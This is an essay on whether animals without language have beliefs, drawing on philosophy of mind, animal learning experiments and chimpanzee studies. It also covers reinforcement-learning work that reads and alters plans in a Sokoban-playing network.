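*Thoughts Animals Can Think* calls the argument from imprecise reports the "specificity argument", and answers it partly with theories on which a content isn't a sentence. On Stalnaker's theory, the dog's belief rules out some possible worlds, whatever words we use to describe them. Jon Barwise and John Perry replaced complete worlds with situations, which are limited parts of the world. *Thoughts Animals Can Think* prefers their account. It seems more natural to say that the dog has a belief about a few square metres of garden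 than about entire worlds.

Hutto (2013), in *Why believe in contentless beliefs?*, takes almost the opposite approach, accepting that animals have beliefs but denying that those beliefs have content. He proposes that the most basic beliefs, in people as well as animals, are attitudes towards situations but don't represent those situations in a way that could be true or false. On his view, only attitudes that depend on language are directed at propositions. This avoids the problem of finding the right sentence, but makes it harder to describe the dog's mistake at the foot of the oak. The obvious explanation for its going to the wrong tree is that it was wrong about where the cat went.

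### Saying which tree without saying how the dog sees it

David Armstrong proposed that we already have a way to report animals' beliefs without claiming to describe them exactly. When we say that a dog believes its master is at the door, we only pick out the man, the door and the relation between them. The dog has its own concepts, one applying to the same man, another to the same door, and a third to roughly the same cases as our word "at". Philosophers call a report *de re*, "about the thing", when it identifies what a belief is about without describing how the believer thinks of it, and *de dicto* when it is also meant to capture the believer's way of thinking.

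Stich objects that ordinary English doesn't work as Armstrong needs it to. In reporting a belief, we do sometimes replace one name for a person with another, but Armstrong would also have to let us replace "is at", or "is a bone", with any phrase that happens to apply to the same things. Suppose Jones believes that the head of his department will audit his class. By coincidence, the only person who will audit it is also the only person who has seen a giant panda give birth in captivity. Nobody would infer that Jones believes the head of department has seen a panda give birth.

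Stich admits that Armstrong could avoid this problem by introducing a new verb, "believes\*", which allows such replacements. His deeper complaint is that Armstrong still assumes an exact report exists, even if psychologists would take generations to find it. But Armstrong could define his verb in terms of the dog's concepts and what they apply to, without assuming that English has a matching sentence. Stich's imagined research on Fido would provide just the information needed for this definition.

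We regularly make do with such reports about people. In an example that Starzak and Newen borrow from Schwitzgebel, Davy comes home from his first day at school in tears, and his mother tells his father that Davy thinks Ms. Sanchez is too strict. Davy doesn't know his teacher's name, but his father still learns from the report why Davy is crying and whom to talk to.

### Simple thoughts and proto-thoughts

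In *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, Hans-Johann Glock accepts that the arguments about opacity, concepts and holism show something about how far thought depends on language. But he denies that they rule out simple thoughts, roughly those an animal can express in what it does. A dog can show that it thinks the cat is up the oak by barking at the tree. Glock still finds it incongruous to say that the dog "thinks" this, because we use the same verb for people, who, unlike dogs, can also doubt that the cat is there, argue for it or take it back.

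Michael Dummett, the British philosopher of language, used the word "proto-thoughts" in *Origins of Analytical Philosophy* (1993) for the kind of thinking a canoeist does when she sees another boat coming and works out in an instant how to avoid it. Dummett thought she does this without words, by imagining movements within the scene in front of her. He held that animals can think this way too, but that their proto-thoughts can't be separated from what they are doing at the time. On his view, a dog could never be struck by a thought about a cat while doing something unconnected with it, whereas the canoeist can remember the near miss over dinner and wonder whether she should have gone left.

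José Luis Bermúdez credits animals with more than this. In *Thinking Without Words* (2003), he uses a form of success semantics to say what they believe. If the dog wants the cat, waiting at the oak can succeed only if the cat is up there.

The dog's behaviour fits the belief that the cat is up the oak tree, but it fits equally well the belief that the cat is up the oldest tree in sight, since that is the same tree. To tell the two descriptions apart, an experimenter has to watch what the dog does in other situations. If the dog later follows the cat to a sapling and ignores a much older tree nearby, "oldest" no longer helps explain its behaviour. Such observations can't show that the dog has *our* concept of an oak, but they can give grounds for ruling out many descriptions, which Davidson said was impossible without speech.

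Bermúdez also attributes a limited substitute for logic to animals. The English word "not" can attach to any sentence. A rat without such a general idea of negation might still treat "empty" and "full" as incompatible properties of a box. If it found a box empty, it would rule out the box being full, and could then choose sensibly between boxes.

### Putting the parts of thoughts together in new ways

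Suppose someone said that a rat could think that the food was in the left box and that the cat was in the right box, but couldn't think that the cat was in the left box. We might wonder whether the rat had separate ideas of the cat and the box, or just two unrelated reactions. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans proposed a requirement on thought that rules out such cases, known as the generality constraint. If *a* and *b* are things, and F and G are properties that could sensibly belong to either, then whoever can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F.

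Someone who speaks a language passes this test easily, because she can rearrange the words. To show that an animal passes, an experimenter would have to teach it some combinations and test it on others. The animal would have to use a new combination appropriately the first time, and preferably for more than one purpose. If the rat learned to avoid the left box only after meeting the cat there several times, that wouldn't be enough, because it could have learned this as a new reaction.

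Alex, a grey parrot trained by the psychologist Irene Pepperberg, comes close to what is needed. Starzak and Newen report that Alex could represent an object as having one of five colours, one of four shapes and one of three materials, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible kinds of object. A parrot that represented the properties separately would need to learn only 12 properties, rather than all 60 kinds. If it learned the properties from half of the kinds and then correctly classified the other half at first sight, that would be good evidence that it could recombine them.

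However, Alex gave his answers in English words, so he isn't a clear example of thought without language. Someone could argue that learning the words "red" and "wooden" allowed him to separate the colour of a block from its material. Honeybees provide some evidence that doesn't involve words. In an experiment that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, bees learned to fly down the corridor whose colour matched the room they had just entered. When the experimenters replaced the colours with smells, the bees chose the matching smell, so they could apply what they had learned about matching to something new.

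Animals may combine ideas freely in one area of life and not in another. According to Starzak and Newen, vervet monkeys can use what they know about their companions in many different ways, but what they know about a leopard or an eagle is closely tied to one way of escaping. Such a monkey meets Evans's constraint in part. The constraint doesn't come in degrees, so Evans would have to say that the monkey doesn't have concepts in the full sense. The monkey might still have beliefs. Starzak and Newen leave open whether the simplest beliefs involve concepts at all.

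### Four criteria and the scrub-jay

Starzak and Newen have their own proposal for when we should say that an animal has beliefs. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020) presents it as four criteria:

- The animal has information about the world.
- It can use the same information in different ways, depending on what it wants.
- The information has parts that the animal can process separately.
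- The animal can recombine these parts in new ways, and the result guides flexible behaviour.

The piping plover, a small shorebird, shows why having information isn't enough. When a predator approaches its nest on foot, the plover pretends to have a broken wing and leads the predator away. It can learn which people are harmless, so it has information and updates it. But once it has classified someone as a threat to its nest, it only pretends to be injured. Learning has changed what sets off the routine but hasn't given the bird another use for the information.

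Scrub-jays do better on these criteria. In Nicola Clayton's experiments, the birds could eat worms and peanuts or hide them for later. Hungry jays tended to eat, and jays that had eaten enough hid what was left, so they used the fact that food was in front of them in two ways, as the second criterion requires. They also kept track of which food they had hidden, where and when, which are the separate parts that the third criterion requires. If they got hungry within a few hours, they went to the worms, which they prefer, but if enough time had passed for the worms to go bad, they went to the peanuts.

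This switch is also evidence for the fourth criterion, because the jay has to combine information about the kind of food, where it is hidden and how much time has passed. According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum, jays also hide their food again later if a rival watched them hide it the first time.

Starzak says the best explanation of the switch is that the birds believe the worms have spoiled. But a jay may have no idea of spoiling, and "those worms won't taste good by now" would explain its choice equally well. We would expect the bird to go to the peanuts on either wording, so we can justifiably say it believes something about the worms before we settle on one.

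Starzak and Newen consider the objection that a memory like this might serve only one kind of activity, here storing and finding food. They accept that the birds' flexibility has limits, but they think belief comes in degrees. The more freely an animal can combine a piece of information with other information and with different desires, the more belief-like its state is. They even apply the term to honeybees in a modest sense. This makes the question easier to investigate, but we then learn only how close bees come to having beliefs, not whether they really have them.

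### Thoughts closed to a creature without words

On these views, animals can have beliefs, but fewer kinds of belief than people have. Murphy's *Donald Davidson* mentions Wittgenstein's remark that we can say a dog expects its master to beat it, but not that it expects him to beat it *tomorrow*. A dog can show that it expects a beating by cringing, but it is hard to think of anything it could do to show that it expects one tomorrow.

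Wittgenstein's example may draw the line in the wrong place. In an experiment Starzak and Newen describe, rats learned that ordinary food in one arm of a maze in the morning meant chocolate in another arm at midday. The rats could apparently expect something at a particular later time. But they had no calendar, and nothing in such an experiment would distinguish expecting chocolate on Wednesday from expecting it the next time the light is like this.

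Many other thoughts depend on human institutions or on distinctions that make no difference to an animal's life. Fido can't think that his owner is the President, because he has no idea of a president. It is hard to see how any animal without a symbol system could think that there are infinitely many prime numbers, or that no cat has ever climbed this oak. In some of these cases the animal may lack only a way to show us the thought, but in others, such as the thought about prime numbers, it probably lacks the means to think it.

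Bermúdez also believes that thoughts about thoughts require language. If he is right, Malcolm's dog can be wrong about where the cat went, and can change its mind when it sees the cat in the maple, but it can't think that its earlier belief was false.

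## Evidence that learners without language represent the world

A sceptic could say that Malcolm's dog was never wrong about the cat. Perhaps seeing a cat run towards a tree sets off barking at that tree, much as a tap below the knee sets off a kick, which is neither true nor false. If everything animals did were like this, they would have habits and reflexes but no mistaken beliefs. Experimenters have found ways to investigate this without relying on language.

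### A test for belief and desire

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a two-part test for whether an animal's action is based on a belief and a desire. It is based on a belief if it depends on the link between the act and its outcome, and on a desire if it changes when the outcome loses its value for the animal. If a rat's lever pressing passes both parts, we can explain it much as we would a person's action, by saying that the rat wants pellets and believes that pressing the lever produces them.

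*Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) defended the test against two critics, Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff. Heyes and Dickinson thought the test needed to be demanding because people see beliefs and desires almost everywhere. People are tempted to see purpose even in sunflowers turning towards the sun and mimosa leaves folding when touched. Heyes and Dickinson argued that claims about animal beliefs won't be credible until someone can say what behaviour would count against them.

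Heyes and Dickinson give the example of a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal came before food. It pecked at the signal whenever the signal appeared. The experimenters then made food follow the signal only if the pigeon did *not* peck. At first the pigeon pecked every time and got no food, and its pecking died away. Food then began to follow the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and according to Heyes and Dickinson such cycles often go on indefinitely.

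The pigeon's behavior doesn't fit Allen and Bekoff's suggestion that an animal in this position might still believe that approaching food brings food, since it sometimes gets some. Chicks in a similar experiment did get food about 30% of the time, even though they kept approaching the bowl when they should have held back. But the pigeon started pecking again after trials on which holding back had brought food, when a bird acting on a belief about the effects of pecking would have had the least reason to peck.

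An animal can also fail the test because the experimenter has changed the wrong thing. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever for sugar solution while hungry, and the experimenter then makes it thirsty instead, expecting this to change how much it wants the solution. Its pressing may not change. Dickinson and a colleague found that rats adjust their pressing to thirst only if they have previously had a chance to consume the rewards while thirsty. So one failure doesn't show that an action is a mere habit, and Heyes and Dickinson never claimed it did.

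### Making the reward worth less

In the best-known experiments of this kind, researchers reduce the value of a reward and then check whether the animal still works for it. Adams and Dickinson published the first in 1981, and Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe it in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Afterwards, some ate the pellets and then received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. Other rats also had pellets and injections, but at separate times. When the rats next had access to the lever, those that had fallen ill after eating the pellets pressed it less than the others.

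The lever produced no pellets during this last stage, so the rats could not have learned on the spot that pressing now led to something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned at different times, that pressing produced pellets and that the pellets were bad. A simple tendency to press on seeing the lever would not have changed just because the pellets had become unpleasant. Millikan's distinction between beliefs and simpler states is useful here, because the rats' information about the lever led to different actions depending on what they wanted.

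In the final stage, the rats that still liked the pellets kept pressing a lever that no longer delivered any. If they believed that pressing produced pellets, that belief was now false.

In Robert Rescorla's experiments in the 1990s, hungry rats could press a lever or pull a chain. One action earned food pellets and the other earned sugar solution. Rescorla then made the rats ill after one of the two rewards. When he tested them without rewards, they did less of the action that had earned the reward paired with illness. Illness might make a rat less active in general, but that would be a poor explanation of this result because it would affect both actions. The rats must have kept track of which action led to which reward.

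Rescorla's result conflicted with earlier work by Balleine and Dickinson, in which rats cut their lever pressing only if they had tasted the sugar solution again after being ill. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the equipment explained the difference. Their rats had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the reward, while Rescorla's rats had no panel to push.

To test this, they trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and half had to do the reverse. After 15 sessions with water as the reward, the rats had a single 30-minute session with sugar solution. Eight rats received lithium chloride immediately afterwards, which made them ill. The other eight received it six hours later, a delay that earlier experiments had shown was too long for the illness to make rats avoid the solution. The next day, all the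 rats had 30 minutes with the lever and chain but no reward. The rats that had been ill straight after the session performed the second action less often than the other group, but performed the first just as often.

In a second experiment, all the rats received the injection immediately. Before the test, half of them tasted the solution again and the others had water. This time the rats that had tasted the solution did less of the *first* action, while the groups didn't differ on the second.

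Balleine and colleagues conclude that actions close to the reward depend partly on Pavlovian learning, and that earlier actions depend on how good or bad the rat has found the reward to be. In Pavlovian learning, a cue affects behaviour because it has regularly come before the reward, as with the pigeon's signal. If they are right, the change in the second action is weak evidence of belief, and the change in the first is better evidence.

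People can behave in the same seemingly irrational way as a rat that has been ill and keeps starting the sequence until it tastes the solution again. Someone who was sick a few hours after eating oysters may order them again and discover her disgust only when the plate arrives. She knew all along that ordering oysters would get her oysters, but she had not yet found out how much less she wanted them.

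### What long practice does

In a later experiment, Adams rewarded some rats for 100 lever presses and others for 500, then made the reward unpleasant. In the test, the rats trained with 100 presses pressed less than rats that still liked the reward, but those trained with 500 pressed just as much. Other researchers have since found the same effect of long practice in human adults.

An action can therefore start out depending on what it leads to and later become a habit. Anyone watching two rats press the lever before the test would have trouble telling which one was pressing out of habit. Dretske suggests that a state becomes a belief, or close to one, when training recruits it to cause pressing because of what it indicates. The shift to habit is awkward for this suggestion, because the description fits the rat with 500 presses as well as the rat with 100, yet only the rat with 100 adjusts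 its pressing to what it wants.

Long practice doesn't always have this effect. Dickinson has suggested that a rat that presses constantly stops keeping track of the link between pressing and reward because it has almost no experience of *not* pressing and getting nothing. In one study, learners who had two actions to choose from during training stayed sensitive to the reward's loss of value, while learners who had only one action did not. This is what Dickinson would expect, since a learner who chooses one action regularly experiences not doing the other.

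The same question applies to the rat that ran to the wrong box on Tuesday. An experimenter could make it ill after it had eaten the food from the boxes, let it taste the food again, and see where it ran next. If it still ran to the last box it had eaten from, and did so only out of habit, Tuesday's run would be poor evidence that it had a false belief.

### Beliefs as probabilities

So far the rat's supposed belief has been all or nothing, but a learner that can't see into the boxes might do better with degrees of confidence. In the mathematics of decision-making, a *belief state* is a list of probabilities, one for each way the unseen part of the world might be. Calling it a belief state doesn't show that it is a belief in the philosophers' sense.

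Bayes' rule specifies how such probabilities should change after an observation. You multiply each possibility's probability by the probability it gave to the observation, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a mouse smells an odour that usually comes before a drink. On 10% of trials there is no drink. On the rest, the drink comes at one of four equally likely moments, so each moment starts with a probability of 0.90/4 = 0.225. If the first moment passes with no drink, that possibility is ruled out, and the remaining possibilities have a total probability of 1 − 0.225 = 0.775. The probability that there will be no drink therefore rises from 0.10 to 0.10/0.775, or about 0.13.

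| Empty moments so far | Total before rescaling | Probability of no drink |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.775 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 1.00 |

In this example, whether and when the drink will come is fixed from the start. If the hidden state can change, there is an extra step before the multiplication. With *b* for the old probabilities and *b′* for the new ones, the full rule is:

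b′(i) ∝ P(observation | i) × Σⱼ P(i | j) b(j)

The sum covers every way the world could have reached state *i* from the states it might have been in a moment ago. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need rescaling.

It is less obvious how a belief state could be false. A mouse whose probability of no drink is 0.18 hasn't made a mistake if the drink then fails to come, but its probabilities can fit the world badly. If the experimenter starts leaving out the drink on half the trials, the correct probability of no drink after two empty moments is 0.50/0.75, or about 0.67, so a mouse still at 0.18 greatly underestimates it. A mouse whose probability of no drink has reached 1 is wrong if a drink arrives.

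### A network trained only to predict reward

Starkweather and colleagues ran a similar experiment with real mice. A drink followed an odour after one of nine delays between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds, with the middle delays the most likely. In one version of the task the drink always came, and in the other it didn't come on 10% of trials. The researchers recorded dopamine neurons, whose activity resembles a prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got. The neurons responded less to later drinks when the drink always came, but more to later drinks when it sometimes didn't.

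Belief states would explain this. If the drink always comes, a mouse that has waited until the last possible moment can be certain of getting it. But if the drink is sometimes left out, by that moment there is about a 0.7 probability that none is coming, so getting one is quite surprising.

The mice might have been working out probabilities like these, but there is another possibility. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, asked whether a learner could solve the task without having belief states built in. They used recurrent neural networks, whose activity depends on their previous activity as well as on the latest input. For each fifth of a second, the input was an odour, a reward or nothing. The networks learned only to predict future reward, by reducing this error:

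error = reward now + 0.93 × next prediction − current prediction

The factor of 0.93 makes rewards count for slightly less the later they come. Nobody gave the networks any information about the structure of the task or trained them to produce belief states.

Hennig and colleagues then calculated the correct belief state at each moment and looked for a weighted combination of the network's activity that matched it. In networks with 50 units, the activity accounted for 61% of the variation in the belief states in the version where the drink always came, up from 38% before training, and 67% in the other version, up from 41%. A reward prediction is a single number, whereas the belief states in these tasks consisted of 25 probabilities, so the networks had acquired much more information than they needed to output.

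The networks' activity also changed over time much as a belief state should. In networks trained with some rewards missing, an odour changed the activity, which then returned to its resting pattern around when it was too late for a reward to arrive. Activity took longer to return in networks that had always received the reward.

Hennig and colleagues found something similar in a task where rewards were either small or ten times larger, and the size could change every five trials. Knowing the current size required remembering recent rewards. Between trials, an example network's activity settled into one pattern after small rewards and another after large ones.

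### Information that a learner may not use

Dretske's point that carrying information is not enough for belief applies here too. A researcher may be able to read a belief state from a network's activity even if the network uses no such state. Similarly, someone who looks at the ripples on a pond may be able to work out where a stone fell in, though the pond does nothing with this information.

Hennig and colleagues' own results make this a serious objection. They could also read belief states from untrained networks that were suitably set up. An odour set off a long series of changes in such a network, and with enough units, some combination of the units' activity could match almost any quantity that depended on the time since the odour. But this activity didn't change over time as a belief state should. In the best of these networks, it took about 200 time steps to return to rest after an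 odour, compared with about 15 for a belief state. Hennig and colleagues therefore consider the pattern of activity over time a better sign of what a network has learned than whether a belief state can be read from the network.

That answers part of the objection, but a state could behave like a belief state over time and still have no effect on what the learner does. Also, networks with only two units predicted reward about as well as the larger ones, although their activity resembled belief states much less. So success at predicting reward doesn't show that a learner has a belief state.

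Some evidence from mice goes beyond resemblance. Hennig and colleagues report that when researchers inactivated the prefrontal cortex in mice doing the task in which the drink sometimes failed to come, the dopamine signals became like those from the task in which it always came. It was as if the mice no longer allowed for getting nothing, but their estimates of *when* the drink would come seemed unaffected. This shows that the prefrontal cortex contributes to the predictions, though switching off a whole region can't show what any particular state in it represents.

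Hennig and colleagues suggest that belief states could be most useful to animals whose goals change, which might search the same place for water when thirsty and for food when hungry. Probabilities about the place would help with both searches. A network that only predicted one reward would have to learn again if that reward lost its value, rather like the rat after 500 presses.

### Reading and changing a plan

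A more direct way to test whether a learner uses a state is to change the state and see what the learner does. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid with walls until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned from rewards over 250 million steps of play. It was "model-free", meaning it had no built-in component for predicting the effects of its moves.

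Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the direction from which the player will next step onto each square, if ever, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, if ever. The probes used the network's activity at the position corresponding to the square. The board doesn't show these future moves, and probes that used the network's activity predicted them far better than probes that used only the board.

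When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' answers on the grid, the answers usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some puzzles, the first route was impossible and the network replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps before it began, the probes' answers became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was using the time to improve its plan.

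They then tried to make the network follow a worse plan. They designed puzzles that could be solved by a short route or a long one, and without intervention the network took the short route. Using the activity patterns that the probes had learned to recognise, they added the pattern for "never" to the network's activity on squares along the short route, and the pattern for moving in the direction of the long route at its start. They counted a success only if the network then solved the whole puzzle by the long route.

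They did this in 200 puzzles where the player could take more than one path and 200 where a box could. Depending on which layer of the network they changed, they succeeded 90–99% of the time with the player's path and 56–81% with the box's. With random patterns of similar strength, they succeeded 4–34% of the time.

The added patterns seem to have changed the network's plan rather than just pushing it in a certain direction. Bush and colleagues stopped adding the directional pattern once the player had stepped onto the relevant square, or had pushed the box off it, and the network still had to find its way through the rest of the puzzle. In the examples they show, its plan for other squares changed too. But they kept adding the "never" pattern at every step, so the network wasn't entirely free to return to its original plan.

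Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked more closely at where another network of the same design stores such a plan. The network's activity forms 96 grids, or channels, each with one value for every square of the board. The team identified 59 that represent routes. In a "right" channel, for instance, a high value on a square means that a box there will go right.

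Wiping the information these 59 route channels carried from one step to the next reduced the network's puzzle-solving rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. Wiping a random 37 of the route channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out part of how the network plans. Its connections extend routes one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase its last few steps so that another route can take its place. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but the researchers got it to solve a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board by making these connections 1.4 times as strong.

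This is good evidence that the network uses what the researchers read from it. It also meets Heyes and Dickinson's requirement that an animal's "cognitive map" must control behaviour that makes sense given what the map represents. When Bush and colleagues changed the plan, the network did what made sense given the new plan, even though the old one was better.

A plan, however, is both directive and descriptive, like Millikan's intention to go to the dentist, so it is not quite a belief. Its descriptive side can be wrong, as when a route requires an impossible push. But the network has only ever had one goal, so these experiments don't show that it could use the same information to pursue a different one, as the rats could with what they knew about the lever.

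### A theorem about general agents

A learner that can pursue many different goals may need to know more about the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of this. They define a world model as an approximation of the probabilities with which each action leads from one state of the environment to another. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

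- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any of them to any other.
- The probabilities don't change over time, and there are at least two possible actions.
- The agent can observe the whole state of the environment, and always does the same thing given the same history and goal.
- For all goals with up to *n* steps, where *n* is more than 1, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

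If all this holds, someone who knows what the agent would do for each goal can work out every transition probability *P* to within

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof gives the agent choices that reveal what it has learned. Suppose pressing a lever lights a lamp 70% of the time. The experimenter gives the agent the goal of pressing ten times and having the lamp light either at most *r* times or more than *r* times, and designs the task so that the agent's actions show which outcome it is trying for. If *r* is 6, "more than 6" is the better choice, with a probability of about 0.65. If *r* is 7, "at most 7" is better, at about 0.62. An ideal agent therefore switches to "at most *r*" when *r* reaches 7, and the experimenter can infer that the lamp lights about seven times in ten.

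This resembles Ramsey's method of finding someone's confidence from bets. But Ramsey used choices to learn what the chooser believed, while Richens and colleagues use them to learn how the world works, which is possible because the agent is good at reaching its goals. If an agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the formula implies that the estimate of the 0.7 probability is off by at most about 0.22 when the agent's goals have up to 11 steps, and by at most about 0.07 when they have up to 101.

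The theorem doesn't apply to agents whose goals concern only what happens next. Richens and colleagues prove that even an ideal agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities. For example, it can choose the better of two levers for the next press without having learned how often either works.

They also tested their method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents didn't meet the last assumption, because they failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

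The theorem doesn't show that any sufficiently capable animal must have beliefs about the world. The rat can't see into its boxes, so it doesn't observe the whole state of its environment, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent in that position would have to learn. They also say they have shown only that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows anything.

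A policy specifies what the agent would do in every situation. Block's table, which has an entry for every possible history, could specify a policy if it also had entries for different goals. If the table was good enough at reaching those goals, we could use Richens and colleagues' method to extract a world model from it, even though nothing inside the mechanical rat kept track of the world. Someone who thinks belief is a pattern in what a creature does could welcome this result, since it shows how closely such a pattern must fit the world. But if belief is an inner state that guides action, we would still need experiments like the ones on the Sokoban networks.

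## Surprise, error and changing one's mind

The Sokoban network dropped routes that wouldn't work, but nothing suggests that it understood it had been wrong about them. Davidson would say that it therefore had no beliefs, because a believer needs the concept of belief and only language can provide that concept. Experiments can test the claim about language fairly directly, since a single infant or animal that understood its own mistakes would refute it. No experiment alone could refute the claim that believers need the concept, because that claim is partly about what belief is. But it would look much less plausible if animals revised their beliefs sensibly without any idea of what a belief is.

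### Two senses of surprise

Davidson's own test was surprise, and the word has two senses that matter here. In one sense, surprise is just a prediction error. Suppose a rat has a number for how much food to expect from the left box, where 1 means food every time and 0 means never. The number is 0.5, and today the rat finds food, so the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A simple learner then moves its number some fixed fraction of the way towards the outcome. If that fraction, the learning rate, is 0.2, the calculation is:

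new value = 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

If the box is empty tomorrow, the value will drop to 0.48. The learner has replaced 0.5 with 0.6, but nothing in it represents the earlier expectation as mistaken.

A prediction error doesn't show that the learner had anything wrong. If the experimenter puts food in the left box on half of all days, a rat's expectation of 0.5 is correct, but it will still be off by 0.5 every day, whether or not the food is there.

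In the other sense, being surprised means realising that one was wrong, as Davidson's man does when he finds no coin in his pocket. To detect this kind of surprise in an animal, an experimenter would need to find behaviour that depends on the animal's having been wrong, and not just on how things turned out.

### Infants who look longer and monkeys that search

In 1992 the psychologist Karen Wynn published experiments on arithmetic in infants as young as five months. As Roskies describes them, Wynn showed an infant a toy and put it behind a screen, then did the same with a second toy. When she lowered the screen, there were either two toys or one, and infants looked longer when there was only one. Wynn got similar results with other small numbers and with subtraction. A mere preference for looking at single toys can't explain the subtraction results, because when one toy is taken from a pair,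 the unexpected outcome is two toys.

Roskies suggests that an infant could do this by forming an image of what should be behind the screen and comparing it with what she sees. That seems possible, but a mismatch between the two would still be a prediction error, though a richer one than the rat's single number. The infant's looking time doesn't show whether she also thinks the image was wrong.

The meaning of longer looking is also in some doubt. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) point out in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that it could reflect surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that researchers can rarely tell which. Infants sometimes prefer what is familiar and sometimes what is new, and psychologists still don't understand the shift well.

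Davidson could reply that infants are at least on their way to having a language. Roskies answers that monkeys, which never learn a language, also look longer at unexpected outcomes. This is a fair answer about language, but it doesn't settle which sense of surprise the monkeys show.

Otto Tinklepaugh had seen a more dramatic reaction in monkeys in 1928. He let a monkey watch him put a piece of banana under a cup, then secretly swapped it for lettuce. The monkey ran to the cup, lifted it and reached out, but didn't take the lettuce. It looked around and behind the cup, and sometimes it turned and shrieked at the people watching. Monkeys that had seen lettuce go under the cup ate it.

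Expecting a certain amount of reward could explain the monkey's disappointment, but not its search. The search makes sense if the monkey expected banana in particular and still thought the banana was nearby. This is good evidence that the monkey had represented which food was under the cup, and that the representation had become false. It is weaker evidence that the monkey understood that its representation was false, because to look elsewhere it only had to change its mind about where the banana was. The shrieking doesn't show that the monkey knew someone had fooled it, since a frustrated monkey might shriek at whoever was there.

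### Treating a guess as a guess

A creature might also show some idea of error before it finds out whether it is right. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, tested nine chimpanzees at Edinburgh Zoo. An experimenter put a grape under one of two cups, either in full view or behind a barrier. After the chimpanzee picked a cup, the experimenter pulled back the other cup, put half a grape in its place and let the chimpanzee choose again. A chimpanzee that had seen the grape go under its cup should keep that cup. One that had guessed had an even chance of a whole grape, which is worth about the same as half a grape for certain.

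The chimpanzees took the half grape on about 11% of trials when they had seen where the whole one went, and on about 53% when they had guessed. All nine took it more often after guessing. This counts against a proposal by the psychologists Brian Leahy and Susan Carey that animals and young infants imagine one place where the food might be and then treat that guess as fact. An animal that did this would hold on to a guess as firmly as to something it had seen.

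The barrier itself may have put the chimpanzees off. In a second experiment, the grape always went behind the barrier, but the number of cups it could be under was either one or two. Ten chimpanzees took the half grape on about 11% of trials with one cup and 37% with two, so the number of possible hiding places also made a difference.

In the last experiment, the experimenter lifted the unchosen cup before the second choice. The chimpanzees usually gave up their guess when they could see it was wrong. They took the half grape on about 71% of trials when the lifted cup had the grape, and on about 13% when it was empty, which meant their guess was right.

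The study's title says that chimpanzees recognise that their guesses could be wrong. But they could have done all this by estimating probabilities about grapes. A chimpanzee that thinks there is a 0.5 probability that its cup hides the grape has good reason to consider the half grape, and it doesn't need an opinion about its own guess. Jones and Call acknowledge that in the last experiment the chimpanzees may have been adjusting a probability rather than drawing a logical conclusion.

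### Strong clues and weak clues

Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues published a more ambitious study, *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, in *Science* in October 2025. They gave chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda clues that pointed to different boxes and compared the animals' choices with a mathematical model of rational belief revision.

To see what such a model predicts, suppose the food is equally likely to be in box A or box B. A sound from A favours A by 2 to 1, meaning that the chimpanzee is twice as likely to hear it if the food is in A. A glimpse of something in B favours B by 9 to 1. By Bayes' rule the odds multiply, so the two clues together favour B by 9 to 2, which is a probability of 9/11, or about 0.82. This figure is the same whichever clue comes first, but the animal should switch from A to B only if it hears the sound first.

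| Order | After the first clue | After both clues | Switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, then sight | A, 0.67 | B, 0.82 | Yes |
| Sight, then sound | B, 0.90 | B, 0.82 | No |

A chimpanzee that always followed the latest clue would switch in both cases, and one that always stuck to its first choice wouldn't switch in either.

Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025) describes the procedure. In the first experiment, the weak clue was the rattle of a box and the strong clue was a view into the other box through a glass pane. In the second, the weak clue was traces of food behind a box and the strong clue was a rattle. On some trials there was only one clue and the chimpanzee got whatever was in the box it picked first, so the animals couldn't predict whether their first or second choice would count.

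*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, a summary of a talk for a 2026 conference, gives statistics for what appear to be the same two experiments, with 15 chimpanzees. The chimpanzees switched significantly more often when the weak evidence came first (χ² = 14.03 in the first experiment and 20.52 in the second, with df = 1 and p < .001 for both).

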